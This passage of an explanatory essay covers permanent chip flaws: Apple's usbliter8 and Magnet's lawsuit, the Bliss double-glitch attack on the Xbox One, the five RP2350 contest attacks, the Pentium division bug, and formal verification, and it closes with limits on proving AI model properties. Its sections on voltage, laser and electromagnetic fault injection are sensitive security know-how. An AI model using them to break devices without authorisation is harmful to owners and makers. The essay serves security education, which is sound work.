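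Another company may have been using the flaw for some time already. On 7 July Magnet Forensics, which makes the phone-unlocking tool GrayKey, sued Paradigm Shift and an engineer named Mario Del Gaudio in a US federal court. Magnet says in its complaint, quoted in 9to5Mac's *New lawsuit alleges unpatchable Apple chip exploit was developed using stolen trade secrets* (2026), that Del Gaudio worked there from November 2023 to November 2024 on a secret capability called "MSG". It alleges that usbliter8 is essentially the same thing. According to The Star's *iPhone hacking firm sues ex-worker over alleged theft of secrets* (2026), Magnet said that it had used the flaw to let customers into iPhones, and that publication had harmed the company by alerting Apple.

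These are allegations, and Magnet has a commercial reason to describe its capability as valuable. But a company has little to gain by falsely telling a court that it was exploiting a flaw in other people's phones. If Magnet is right, people who had followed Stortz's advice and bought an A12 or A13 phone were exposed to some government agencies before anyone could warn them. Investigators use such tools to recover evidence of serious crimes, but the secrecy kept Apple from designing protections and owners from deciding whether to replace their phones.

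Magnet's complaint also suggests that a maker can reduce the value of a flaw it cannot repair. Apple cannot repair the ROM, so the flaw should have kept all its value after publication if only a repair could reduce it. Magnet evidently expected Apple to make the flaw less useful in some other way, as it had with iOS 14.

Paradigm Shift had handled the disclosure more conventionally, telling Apple first and coordinating the release with the company's security team, according to 9to5Mac's *New unpatchable exploit targets Apple devices with A12 and A13 chips*. It then published working code with its explanation. The Star reports that Paradigm Shift also develops hacking tools for government customers, so the publication may have been partly an advertisement. Owners needed the warning, but, as with Temkin's release of the Tegra exploit, it is less clear that they needed the code.

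The lawsuit got the original material taken down. MacRumors' *Lawsuit Filed After Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Hit With New Unpatchable Exploit* (2026) reports that Paradigm Shift had removed its post by 24 July. Three days later, Chawake's *usbliter8 lawsuit forces 'unpatchable' iPhone hack offline* (2026) reported that a judge had ordered the exploit offline. By then the code had been public for about a month, and Elcomsoft had published its own version. An order against Paradigm Shift could not remove the copies that other people had already made.

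### Replacing the phone

Hatleback and colleagues knew of no practical solution to checkm8 and advised that only replacing the device with one that has an unaffected chip would guarantee immunity. Paradigm Shift gave similar advice about usbliter8, calling newer hardware "the most effective mitigation", so in both cases the owner has to pay for a replacement.

The history of the A12 shows that a new phone, though immune to the flaw that prompted the purchase, may contain another that nobody has published. For most people, whose phones are unlikely to reach a well-equipped attacker, a strong passcode is probably better value than a new phone. A journalist who expects to have a phone seized at a border has a much better reason to buy one with the latest chip, and may have to do so more than once.

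Apple still supports some of the flawed phones. Its iOS 27 update, released in September 2026, runs on the iPhone 11 and later models, including the second-generation SE, according to MacRumors' *Which iPhones Support Every iOS 27 Feature?* (2026). Phones with the flawed A13 chip can therefore receive any new protection Apple builds into iOS 27. The iPhone XS and XR, which have A12 chips and the same boot ROM flaw, cannot run it.

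## Xbox One and RP2350: boot ROMs built and tested to resist attack

Nvidia and Apple could have avoided their boot ROM flaws by writing or configuring a few lines of code differently. But an attacker can also make correct code fail by disturbing the chip that runs it. Microsoft and Raspberry Pi designed their boot ROMs to resist such attacks. Microsoft built elaborate defences into the Xbox One, its 2013 games console, and said little about them for years. Raspberry Pi, a British company best known for cheap hobby computers, paid outsiders to attack its RP2350, a chip that costs about a dollar.

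### Fault injection

A processor works reliably only within certain limits of voltage, temperature and timing. If someone cuts the voltage for a tiny fraction of a second, the processor may skip an instruction or store a wrong value, then carry on normally. Engineers call this fault injection, or glitching. Suppose a boot ROM checks the software's signature and halts if it is wrong. If a glitch makes the processor skip the halt instruction, it may run the unapproved software.

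Raspberry Pi's *Understanding RP2350's security features* describes several other methods. An attacker can send false signals down the chip's clock line, fire an electromagnetic pulse at one area of the chip, or open the package and aim a laser at individual transistors. Because nobody can predict exactly what a given disturbance will do, attackers tend to build a rig that repeatedly restarts the device, disturbs it at a slightly different moment each time, and records what happens.

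Microsoft knew about the technique long before 2013. Hackers had already broken its previous console, the Xbox 360, with an attack called the Reset Glitch Hack, according to TechSpot. Even a mathematical proof that the new console's boot code was correct would not have ruled out such an attack, because the proof would assume that the processor carries out every instruction.

### Designing the Xbox One against its owner

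Tony Chen began working on Xbox security in 2011 and helped design the Xbox One with the chip maker AMD, according to Microsoft's staff profile, *Tony Chen*. He first explained the design publicly in 2019. *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (Chen, 2019) points out that by then the console had been on sale for nearly six years without anyone cracking it to enable piracy or cheating. Hackers had done this to every earlier generation of consoles.

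*Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), a report by the firmware company 3mdeb on one of Chen's talks, explains why console makers most need to keep out the console's owner, although security engineers usually protect a computer's owner from other people. Console makers sell the hardware below cost and make their money on games, and the owner has the machine at home and can connect anything to it.

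Microsoft decided to trust only the main processor chip. Its smallest features measured about 28 nanometres, which made it uneconomic for an owner to alter. An owner could replace any other part with an imitation, so Microsoft treated everything from the flash storage, the disk and the working memory as possibly hostile. It also assumed someone was probing every pin on the chip.

Microsoft aimed to make an attack cost more than ten games, or about $600, and did not try to stop people with a semiconductor laboratory. A target like this helps engineers judge when a defence is good enough. But 3mdeb's report does not make clear whether the $600 had to cover the original research or only the cost of repeating the attack on another console. The two costs can differ greatly, as the $60 dongle for the Switch showed.

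The design also limited what an attacker could gain from a successful attack. Each stage of start-up could access a decryption key only while it needed it. The operating system, the layers beneath it and the firmware each had separate protections, and breaking one version did not let an attacker decrypt the next, according to Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026).

These later layers sometimes failed. In 2024 two developers released Collateral Damage, an exploit that worked through an app called Game Script. According to De Meo's *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online*, it gave users control of the part of the system where apps run but did not allow piracy. Microsoft patched the flaw, removed the app from its store and blocked it, according to Xbox One Research's *A few things have happened since the last news recap* (2024).

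Microsoft could not patch the Xbox One's boot ROM, so it kept the code short and added defences. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The "Unhackable" Xbox One* puts the ROM at about 64 kilobytes, of which only about 19 were executable code. The ROM paused for random lengths of time so that an attacker could not easily tell which instruction was running. The chip had no working debug connection. A memory protection unit restricted which areas of memory each routine could use, to limit the damage from a fault in any one of them.

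In crtasm's forum thread *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'*, a commenter called mike_hearn adds that the ROM kept a running record of its own steps to detect any that were missing. Microsoft wrote all of this code itself and never published it, so somebody had to photograph the chip under an electron microscope and turn the images into bits to read it. mike_hearn says the code had no bugs. Nobody can be that sure, but the attack that finally worked did not depend on a bug in the code.

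### Bliss

Security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented the attack, named Bliss, at the reverse-engineering conference RE//verse in March 2026. The reset method that worked on the Xbox 360 was not possible on this console, so Gaasedelen disturbed the voltage instead. This was difficult to time because the chip's activity was so hard to observe. Gaasedelen had to build new tools to observe it, according to Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026). Small changes in power consumption and flash storage traffic roughly indicated how far the ROM code had run.

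Bliss uses two glitches during a single start-up. The first makes the processor skip the loop that sets up the memory protection unit, so areas of memory are never isolated from each other. The second comes while the ROM is copying the header of the next piece of software from flash storage. The owner can choose the header's contents, and if the glitch corrupts the copy in the right way, the processor jumps into the header and runs those contents as instructions. This happens before the ROM has checked a signature or derived any keys, so the attacker can decrypt and replace all the software that loads afterward.

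Each glitch succeeds about 1% of the time, by Semiconductor Engineering's account. If the two are independent, the chance that both succeed in one start-up is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000. Somebody who made 10,000 attempts would have about a 63% chance of at least one success, and 30,000 attempts would raise it to about 95%. That sounds like a strong defence, but a machine makes the attempts. If each took one second, 10,000 would take less than three hours. Finding the right settings in the first place was much harder and took millions of trial runs, which later attackers may largely be able to skip.

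Pure Xbox (2026) reports that Bliss works only on the original 2013 model, not on the later Xbox One S and One X. Microsoft had strengthened its defences by then. Weston's 2018 conference slides, *Hardening With Hardware*, list protection against glitching among the features of the One X. The CyberSec Guru's *How the Xbox One Was Finally Hacked After 12 Years* attributes the later models' resistance to a second security core and circuits that monitor for disturbances. Nobody has shown publicly that these defences can be beaten, though few people have spent years trying.

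Microsoft can also protect its online service to some extent. A hacked console may be able to hide what software it is running, but mike_hearn notes that Microsoft could still detect on its servers that the console is a 2013 model and trust it less.

### A prize for breaking the RP2350

In August 2024, Raspberry Pi launched the RP2350, a microcontroller, which is a small computer on a single chip that companies build into other products. It checks signatures at start-up and halts if its sensors detect a glitch. A separate circuit inserts random delays and checks that the program's steps happen in order. These defences are similar to some of the Xbox One's, though the RP2350 is meant for ordinary gadgets.

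The company gave 30,000 people at DEF CON, a large hacker conference, an electronic badge containing the new chip. It also offered $10,000 to the first person who could extract a secret 128-bit number from a locked chip. The number was stored in one-time-programmable memory, which holds each bit in an antifuse, a kind of one-time fuse. Under the rules, the chip ran only signed software, which blocked access to the secret as soon as it started.

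Nobody won in the month the contest was due to last. Raspberry Pi's *30,000 badges and still no hack?* doubled the prize to $20,000 and extended the deadline to the end of the year. But one reader replied that they had not wanted to make permanent changes to their badge and had only just managed to buy a board containing the chip. If many others were in the same position, the lack of a winner in the first month was weak evidence that the chip was secure. Raspberry Pi had also hired Hextree, a security company, so that it would learn something useful even if no contestant succeeded, according to Tom's Hardware's *Raspberry Pi's RP2350 Hacking Challenge results announced*.

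By January 2025 four contestants had broken the RP2350 in different ways, and Hextree had found a fifth way. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* explained all five attacks, all of which required physical access. The company paid each winner the full $20,000.

Aedan Cullen attacked the circuit that reads the chip's security settings as it starts. The circuit regularly reads and checks a known value to detect power failures. Cullen cut the power to the memory just after one of these checks, and the memory kept returning the known value in place of the real settings. Used as settings, that value happened to turn on debugging and start a different pair of processor cores, which made it easy to read out the secret.

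Marius Muench used a voltage glitch to attack the boot ROM's restart command. One kind of restart runs code at an address the caller chooses, without checking a signature, and only approved software is supposed to be able to request it. The ROM code that received the command had strong protection against glitches, but it passed the request to a shared routine that relied on earlier checks. Skipping a single instruction in that routine was enough for the attack to work. The glitch detectors might have caught this, but *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) explains that Raspberry Pi had tuned them for the chip's normal clock speed, and the USB start-up code ran at a slower one.

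Kévin Courdesses avoided the glitch detectors by using a laser. The boot ROM loads new software into memory and then computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, to compare with the signature. A well-timed laser pulse made the boot ROM hash some properly signed software instead, while leaving Courdesses's own code ready to run. Courdesses built the laser equipment on a limited budget and published the manufacturing files with *Laser Fault Injection on a Budget* (2025), written under the name courk, so that others could build it too.

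Hextree used electromagnetic pulses, which affected such a small area that the detectors often missed them. Two pulses during start-up stopped the ROM from properly locking a section of the one-time memory, so a computer could read that section over USB.

The security company IOActive exposed the chip's memory and scanned it with a beam of ions, without trying to make the chip misbehave. Chip makers use this method to investigate manufacturing failures. The scan showed whether each pair of neighbouring bits contained at least one 1, but not yet which bits were 1s. The team believes the method will work on antifuse memory in general, which many companies use to store their most sensitive keys.

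### The corrected chip

Raspberry Pi was selling a new version of the chip, called A4, within a year of the original launch. The boot ROM's contents depend on the wiring between the chip's components, so the company could correct the code by changing only a few layers of wiring. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* lists what this achieved.

| Attack | What it exposed | Protection for chips already sold | A4 version |
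|---|---|---|---|
| Power cut (Cullen) | Circuit that reads security settings | None | New circuitry |
| Voltage glitch (Muench) | Boot ROM: restart command | Turn off the risky kind of restart | New ROM code |
| Laser (Courdesses) | Boot ROM: signature check | None | New ROM code |
| Electromagnetic pulses (Hextree) | Boot ROM: memory locks | Turn off the USB bootloader | New ROM code |
| Ion beam (IOActive) | Antifuse memory | Store secrets in disguised form | No change |

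A product maker can disguise a secret in the antifuse memory by storing each bit as a pair, either 01 or 10. Both pairs contain exactly one 1, so IOActive's method can't distinguish them. Raspberry Pi also recommends recovering each secret by hashing a larger block of such pairs, in case somebody improves the method enough to tell them apart.

The new ROM code and circuitry did not help anyone who already had a chip. Raspberry Pi had sold more than half a million of its own RP2350 boards by then, and other companies had built the chip into their products. Raspberry Pi stopped making the original version and withdrew unsold chips from distributors, but it promised only that its finished boards would "eventually" switch to A4. One customer reported that a reseller planned to sell its old boards first. Buyers could therefore still receive new boards with a boot ROM the company knew was flawed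 for a while after the correction.

In September 2026 a different team broke A4: Ledger Donjon, the research group of Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys. The team set up the chip as the first contest had required, with the glitch detectors at their most sensitive. The RP2350 has a supposedly permanent setting that disables debugging, but trusted software can override it by changing a few bits in a register, a small store inside the processor. *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026) describes how the team found that register by the faint light its transistors gave off, changed two of the bits with a laser, and read out a secret.

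This required dismantling the chip's package and about $250,000 of laboratory equipment. Tyler August's *Laser Your Way Into Debug Mode On The RP2350* (2026) still called it "a pretty secure chip, all things considered", which seems fair for a one-dollar chip. However, A4 may not be expensive to attack, because somebody might manage it with cheaper equipment than Ledger Donjon's, as Courdesses did with the original. A4's protection also depends on what a product maker stores in it. If every unit of a product contains the same key, an attacker needs to dismantle only one to get it.

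### The second contest

Raspberry Pi launched another $20,000 challenge alongside A4, this time for a side-channel attack on the code that decrypts software when the RP2350 starts. A side-channel attacker watches a chip without disturbing it. A chip's power consumption varies slightly with the data it is processing, so an attacker who records it many thousands of times may be able to work out a secret key.

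After nearly six months, nobody had won Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2*. The company then made the task easier by removing one of the main defences, which shuffled the order of the calculations. It also extended the deadline for a second time, to 31 October 2026. It does not appear to have announced a winner since.

That is mildly encouraging. Raspberry Pi's own tests had found a faint pattern that distinguished an all-zeros key from an all-ones key, but the company could not use it to narrow down a real key. Still, the first contest had also looked like a success for the chip after one month, and four people had broken it by the end of the fifth month. One reader thought the prize was far too small to attract people with the necessary skills. Muench had spent several months on the first contest, so $20,000 would be low pay for a specialist, and anyone who found a valuable weakness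 might earn more by keeping it secret.

Hiring Hextree probably gave better evidence than the contest about any defence that survived, because a company that pays for a test knows what the testers tried, for how long and with what equipment. A contest organiser who hears nothing can't tell whether experts tried and failed or nobody tried. The contest's strength was its variety, since its four winners found four quite different weaknesses, including one in the memory itself, which a team hired to test the boot process had little reason to examine.

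### What the two approaches bought

The boot ROM in the 2013 Xbox One went more than twelve years without a public break, which covered that model's entire commercial life. A commenter in crtasm's thread notes that Microsoft had stopped making the console by 2020. Any piracy that Bliss now makes possible will cost game publishers little, and Bliss may help people repair consoles with corrupted storage.

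The ROM may explain only part of that record. Microsoft let owners install their own programs through an official developer mode, so people who only wanted to run homemade software didn't need to break the console. Hobbyists had already extracted decrypted games with the help of Collateral Damage, according to one of its developers. The record also leaves out any breaks that were kept private. 3mdeb's report mentions a group that bought several consoles and scraped the chips down layer by layer to map them, apparently with some success.

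Raspberry Pi paid to learn about its mistakes early. The four prizes totaled $80,000, or less than 16 cents for each board the company had sold by the time of the correction, though Hextree's fee and the new wiring would have added to that. The company said it wanted to find weaknesses before the chip became common in products that needed strong security. This was sensible, because a hobbyist who uses an RP2350 to control lights loses nothing if somebody defeats its signature check. Early buyers who did rely on that check learned which protections to turn on, but two of the attacks had no remedy except a new chip.

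To protect those buyers as well, Raspberry Pi would have had to give contestants sample chips and wait for the results before selling any. Judging by what happened, that would have delayed the launch by most of a year. A better compromise might have been to sell the chip immediately for general use and advise customers who needed secure start-up to wait for the tested version. Developers who pay for adversarial testing of an AI model before publishing its weights face the same choice about timing.

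Eben Upton, Raspberry Pi's chief executive, conceded in a comment under the announcement of the results that publishing exploits has downsides and that the best policy may change as more vulnerable devices come into use. Publishing was less risky for Raspberry Pi because it could replace its ROM code within a year. Microsoft, with millions of identical consoles in homes, would have taken a larger risk by inviting the public to attack them after launch. It could have hired a team to attack the console privately before launch.

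### Whether the makers could have foreseen the attacks

Microsoft and Raspberry Pi both expected glitching. According to Thinkst, Microsoft intended its ROM to withstand several precisely aimed glitches in one start-up. Both companies seem to have overestimated how hard a second glitch would be for an attacker. Hextree could produce its double fault on the RP2350 fairly reliably, and Raspberry Pi admitted afterwards that it had overestimated the difficulty of combining faults, even with random delays. It had also overestimated how effective its glitch detectors were and how much a laser attack would cost.

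Microsoft could have tested its assumption before the Xbox One went on sale. Its engineers had the source code and could have built test chips with working debug connections, so they would have needed far fewer trial runs than Gaasedelen, who had to infer everything from outside. They may well have done some of this testing. If they had found that one glitch could disable memory protection, they could have made the ROM check that the protection was on before copying anything from flash. An attacker might then have needed a third glitch. If each glitch succeeded 1% of the time, the average would rise from 10,000 attempts to a million, or from about three hours to more than eleven days at one attempt per second.

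Reviewers could also have looked for the most dangerous moments in the boot process. Bliss, the Tegra exploit and Courdesses's laser attack all take advantage of the short time between a boot ROM loading data into memory and checking a signature, so that period is an obvious place to concentrate defences and testing, whatever kind of fault an attacker might use.

Some of the RP2350's weaknesses were harder to anticipate. Cullen's attack relied on an unlucky match between the memory's behaviour during a power cut and the value the designers had picked for their check. Raspberry Pi had bought the antifuse memory from a supplier, much as Apple had bought its USB controller. Most engineers considered that kind of memory very hard to read. Ledger Donjon's target was easier to spot, because Raspberry Pi's datasheet explains that software can override the permanent debug setting by changing one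 register.

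## The Pentium division bug: replacement and proof

Most people who owned a flawed Switch, iPhone or RP2350 had to keep it or buy another one. In December 1994 Intel agreed to replace flawed Pentiums, then its newest processors, free for every owner who asked. The flaw, which was unrelated to security, occasionally made the chip give wrong answers when dividing. As with a boot ROM, the mistake was in the chip itself, so Intel could not correct a Pentium it had already sold. The episode cost the company $475 million, and Intel later relied much more on mathematical proof to check its designs.

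### Five missing table entries

A person doing long division estimates how many times the divisor goes into the remainder (the amount still to be divided), subtracts, and moves on to the next digit. The Pentium did the same in base 4, using only the digits −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Because digits could be negative, the next digit could correct one that was slightly too high, so the chip needed only a rough estimate at each step. It looked up this estimate in a table of 2,048 entries, using the first few bits of the divisor and of the remainder.

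*Intel's $475 million error* (2024), an analysis of the chip under a microscope, explains the limits of this method. If *p* is the remainder, *d* the divisor and *q* the digit from the table, each step computes

new *p* = 4 × (*p* − *q* × *d*).

The ratio *p*/*d* has to stay between −8/3 and 8/3, or later digits cannot make up the difference. Suppose the ratio is 2.6. Subtracting the correct digit, 2, leaves 0.6, and multiplying by 4 gives 2.4, which is within the limits. If the table gives 0 instead, the new ratio is 4 × 2.6 = 10.4, and the rest of the answer is wrong. Five entries in the Pentium's table contained 0 when they should have contained 2.

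The best-known example is 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727. Coe's *Inside the Pentium FDIV Bug* gives the correct answer as 1.3338204. Gwennap's *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?* suggested a test that anyone could run in a spreadsheet by doing the division and multiplying the result by 3,145,727, which should return the original number. A flawed Pentium returned 4,195,579, which is 256 too low, so its answer to the division must have been about 1.3337391. This error of one part in 16,000 is about as large as the flaw could produce.

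In binary, 3,145,727 is 10 followed by twenty 1s. The Pentium divided incorrectly only when the divisor began with one of five patterns and continued with a long run of 1s, and even then only for some numerators. If all numbers are equally likely, about one division in 9 billion gives a wrong result.

Intel blamed an error in a script that copied the table into the chip's design, but the microscope analysis found 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless, in a pattern that suggests somebody instead used the wrong formula for the table's upper boundary. Janeba's *The Pentium Problem* mentions another claim, that someone had wrongly proved the chip would never use those entries. Whatever the cause, testers who believed the entries were unused would have had no reason to test them.

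Intel corrected the table by putting 2 in the five faulty entries and in every unused one. This made the table's boundaries less jagged, so the circuit needed about a third fewer terms. If Intel had filled the table this way from the start, the mistake about the boundary would have been harmless.

### Who needed a new chip

Intel found the flaw in its own testing by the middle of 1994, considered it trivial, and quietly corrected the design for future chips. Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor, found it independently that October while doing research on prime numbers. Intel's technical support dismissed his report, so he emailed computer magazines and other people who might be interested. CNN was covering the story by late November.

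At first Intel offered replacements only to people who could show that they needed them. According to Gwennap, callers who said they did heavy numerical work could get a new chip within two weeks, with a $400 deposit to ensure they returned the old one. Intel tried to talk everyone else out of a replacement. Gwennap understood that the company would eventually give in to anyone who insisted, but *Intel's $475 million error* reports that customers who failed to convince an Intel engineer did not get one.

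Intel defended this policy by estimating that a typical spreadsheet user would meet the error once in 27,000 years. IBM, which sold computers containing the Pentium, stopped shipping them on 12 December and published a very different estimate.

| | Intel | IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a division goes wrong | 1 in 9 billion | 1 in 100 million |
| Divisions per user per day | 1,000 | 4.2 million |
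| Average time between errors | 27,000 years | 24 days |

Intel had assumed that every pattern of bits was equally likely. IBM (1994) objected that people calculate with simple decimals, which produce dangerous divisors much more often. For example, a computer cannot store 4.1 or 1.1 exactly, so 4.1 − 1.1 comes out slightly below 3 and ends in a long run of 1s in binary. IBM estimated that one divisor in 1,000 was dangerous and that one numerator in 100,000 would then trigger the error, so one division in 100 million would go wrong. It assumed that a user calculated continuously for 15 minutes a day, at about 4,700 divisions per second.

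IBM estimated a chance of error per division 90 times higher than Intel did, but its estimate of the number of divisions was 4,200 times Intel's. Most of the disagreement was therefore about how people use spreadsheets, and IBM's assumption about that is hard to defend. Gwennap pointed out that a spreadsheet usually takes a fraction of a second to recalculate and mostly repeats the same divisions. IBM also sold processors that competed with Intel's.

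Intel's estimate was reasonable for casual users but not for everyone. An engineering program might perform 100 million divisions a day. Even at Intel's error rate, it would get a wrong answer about every three months, and the chip gave no warning.

On 19 December Intel offered a replacement to every owner. Gwennap had considered this impractical because replacing 4 to 5 million chips at $250 each would cost more than $1 billion. The limited offer would probably have cost less than $10 million. The actual cost of the full offer was lower than estimated, at $475 million, presumably because many owners never asked for a new chip.

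*Intel's $475 million error* concludes that replacing the chips was a huge expense for little gain, because apparently only Nicely had noticed the flaw in actual use. The paper is probably right that the flaw did little harm, but Intel was asking owners to justify themselves after hiding the flaw from them for months. Owners could also see the mistake by typing one calculation into a spreadsheet, which Ken Shoemaker, a Pentium engineer, thought explained much of the outcry. Switch owners, by contrast, could use their consoles for years without seeing any sign of the Tegra flaw. Whether a maker pays for a flaw may depend more on how visible the flaw is than on how much damage it does.

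Intel was also well placed to replace the flawed chips because it had already designed a corrected one, and a service centre could swap the processor without replacing the computer. In the meantime, software makers could add a workaround. Their programs checked for divisors that could trigger the bug and, when they found one, scaled both numbers in the division by the same factor, which leaves the answer unchanged. This slowed programs by less than 5%, but it protected only people who obtained the new versions.

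Intel also made later processors easier to fix. The Pentium's microcode, the built-in code that translates a processor's more complicated instructions into simple steps, was in ROM. Beginning with the Pentium Pro in 1995, a computer could load small corrections to the microcode each time it started. Intel had added this feature for its own debugging, but the division flaw showed how useful it could be for fixing processors already sold.

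### From sampling to proof

A tester tries some inputs and hopes the rest behave the same way. An instruction that takes two 80-bit numbers has 2<sup>160</sup> possible inputs, more than 10<sup>48</sup>, so nobody can try more than a tiny fraction. Testing is also slow before the chip exists, because engineers have to simulate it. Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues report in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* that a full simulation of that processor ran at 2 to 3 cycles per second, compared with 2.66 billion on the finished chip. All the simulation Intel could do on a large server farm before manufacture covered no more than a few minutes of the real chip's running time.

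Formal verification proves that a design has some property for every possible input. One technique that Intel uses, symbolic simulation, runs the circuit on symbols instead of numbers. For a circuit that adds two bits, *a* and *b*, the simulation might produce a formula in which the last digit of the result is 1 whenever exactly one of *a* and *b* is 1. Engineers then compare this formula with a specification, a precise statement of what the circuit should do. If the two match, the circuit is correct for all inputs. Complicated operations such as division produce formulas too large to handle, so engineers split the operations into steps and prove each step correct separately.

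Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021), two Intel engineers, say that the company has concentrated on verifying arithmetic by proof since the Pentium flaw. The first large effort, on the Pentium Pro, was a research project. For the Core i7, proof became the main way to check the whole execution cluster, the part of the processor that carries out calculations (Kaivola et al., 2009). The cluster handles more than 2,700 microinstructions, the small steps into which the processor breaks its work. Intel still tested the cluster early on but dropped the usual later stage, in which testers generate huge numbers of random cases to cover every situation they can think of.

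The work took about 20 person-years, with five to eight people on it at any time. Kaivola and colleagues say this was comparable to a normal testing team, "perhaps slightly on the high side". They built on tools and proofs from earlier processors, so a company starting from nothing should expect to need more effort.

Three bugs got past the proofs and into the first manufactured chips, fewer than in any other cluster, and Intel found and fixed them before production. The proofs missed two more, which whole-chip testing caught before manufacture. In two of the five cases, the engineers had not finished the relevant proof in time. In the other three, the specification was wrong. One error arose because both the circuit and its specification reused material from an earlier project and missed an intended change, so they matched each other but not what Intel wanted.

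A specification can also leave something out. Proofs that every calculation gives the right answer do not rule out data leaking between operations unless the specification forbids it. Bar Kama and Kaivola describe a new use of symbolic simulation to look for such leaks in the execution cluster, a part of the processor that Intel had been verifying for years. They found possible leaks that nobody had known about.

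### Keeping the permanent part small

Boot code suits formal verification because it is short. *Model checking boot code from AWS data centers* (Cook, Khazem and colleagues, 2020) describes a proof, first published in 2018, about the first code to run when a server in Amazon's data centres receives power. The team used a model checker, a program that examines every way code can behave. The boot code had 783 lines and 98 loops, and each loop had a fixed maximum number of repetitions, so the tool could follow all of them to the end.

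They proved that the first stage of this code is memory safe, meaning that it never reads or writes outside the memory it is supposed to use. The proof holds for every configuration of the server and its devices, and for any second-stage program, including a malicious one. It took about ten minutes to run on one processor core. It was harder to extend the tool to handle features that are common in boot code but rare elsewhere, such as fixed memory addresses that control devices.

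The proof did not cover everything in the 783 lines. Cook and colleagues assumed that the routines for cryptography, error-detecting checksums and printing messages had no side effects, so the proof could have missed a memory error inside one of them. They also ignored a loop that flashes the console lights when start-up fails. Memory safety is also only one property, and code that has it can still accept a forged signature.

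A proof like this should have caught the Tegra flaw, in which the boot ROM copied as many bytes as an outsider requested. It would probably have missed usbliter8, because the faulty write came from the USB controller, not Apple's code. It would also have missed Bliss, which relied on glitches.

Later Amazon work suggests that such proofs can become routine. *Code-Level Model Checking in the Software Development Workflow* draws on four years of applying model checking to boot loaders, encryption code and other low-level software, and finds that the effort is reasonable and predictable.

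OpenTitan, an open-source project that designs security chips, tries to limit how much code has to be perfect. In the version meant for building into larger chips, it splits the boot ROM in two. OpenTitan's *Boot, ROM execution and Patching* says the first part must be simple, the same in every chip, and impossible to patch. Code for a particular chip goes in the second part, which the maker can correct by burning signed patches into fuses. New security features also go there first, so engineers can test them before making them permanent. Anything that doesn't need to be in either ROM goes in rewritable flash memory.

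OpenTitan's patch fuses can still take patches after sale, though only as a rare backup, whereas the factory blocked the Tegra's before sale. OpenTitan's first ROM checks the signature on each patch, so a mistake in the checking code would be permanent.

OpenTitan's documentation describes this ROM as "guaranteed to be fully verified and to be free of bugs". That guarantee is better understood as a goal, since OpenTitan's *Testplan*, a checklist for the boot ROM, mostly calls for tests and sign-offs. All the start-up tests must pass in simulation and on a programmable chip that imitates the final one, and no blocking problems may remain open. Several parties must separately confirm the ROM's digital fingerprint before the design goes to the factory, so that nobody can substitute different code at the last moment.

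Independent review can find mistakes that the designers missed. Caliptra is an open design for a similar security component in server chips, developed by Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and AMD. In 2023 Microsoft hired the security company NCC Group to examine it for 30 person-days. *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023) reported a serious flaw in the boot ROM. The larger chip containing Caliptra could interfere with the circuit that computes hashes, so that the ROM verified a genuine program and then loaded a malicious one. Courdesses's laser attack on the RP2350 had much the same effect. The developers had fixed every reported problem by mid-October, which was easy because the ROM code had not yet been built into chips.

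Caliptra uses Rust, a programming language whose automatic checks prevent most memory errors, but its code contained hundreds of sections in which programmers had switched off some of those checks. Kisliakov and colleagues reported that they did not have time to examine all of these sections, so they concentrated on the ones an attacker was most likely to reach.

### What a model developer can specify

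Division is easy to specify because a published standard defines the correct answer down to the last bit. Memory safety is also fairly easy to specify. Both properties had precise definitions before anyone tried to prove that a system satisfied them, but most of what people want from an AI model has no such definition.

Researchers can already prove some things about neural networks, the kind of program that a model's weights define, and they compare their tools in an annual competition. In 2025, eight teams tackled 16 regular sets of problems and 9 extended ones (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 contest again required every specification to be in a standard mathematical format (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP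 2026)*).

Suppose a network recognises road signs. A typical specification starts with one picture of a stop sign, *x*, and requires the network to answer "stop" for every picture *x*′ in which no pixel differs from *x* by more than a small amount *ε*:

|*x*′<sub>*i*</sub> − *x*<sub>*i*</sub>| ≤ *ε* for every pixel *i*.

This covers far more pictures than anyone could test, but all of them look almost identical to the first. It does not guarantee that the network will recognise a stop sign partly covered in snow, because nobody can write down exactly which arrangements of pixels count as such a sign.

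A specification is even harder to write for a language model. To prove that a model never helps anyone make a biological weapon, a developer would have to define "help" for every possible conversation, including requests in code or spread over many innocent-looking questions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found no system that could reliably turn ambiguous requirements into complete formal specifications across open-ended tasks. Some developers train models to follow a written list of principles, but according to the survey, these have no formal meaning. The principles may conflict, and nobody can prove that a model complies with any of them.

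AI is making the proofs themselves much easier to produce. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), models since late 2025 have crossed a threshold in formal proof. A model can propose thousands of arguments, and a conventional proof checker can reject the bad ones. But the checker cannot detect a wrong specification. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) finds that traditional verification does little to show whether a specification captures what people intended. Easier proofs will therefore probably help chip makers more than model developers, at least for the properties that matter most in a model.

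Developers can specify some behaviour of the ordinary software around a model. They might prove that an agent cannot delete a file without permission, or that every answer passes through a filter before a user sees it. These guarantees are useful while the developer runs the model, but anyone who downloads the weights can run it without that software.

A proof about a model's weights would apply only to the exact values the developer checked. Cook and colleagues could cover every configuration an attacker might choose because none of those configurations changed the code. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a comparable proof about a safeguard would have to cover every modified version a user could make. In current open-weight models, the safeguard would usually fail in at least one of those versions.

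## Pacemakers and insulin pumps: when an update is risky or impossible

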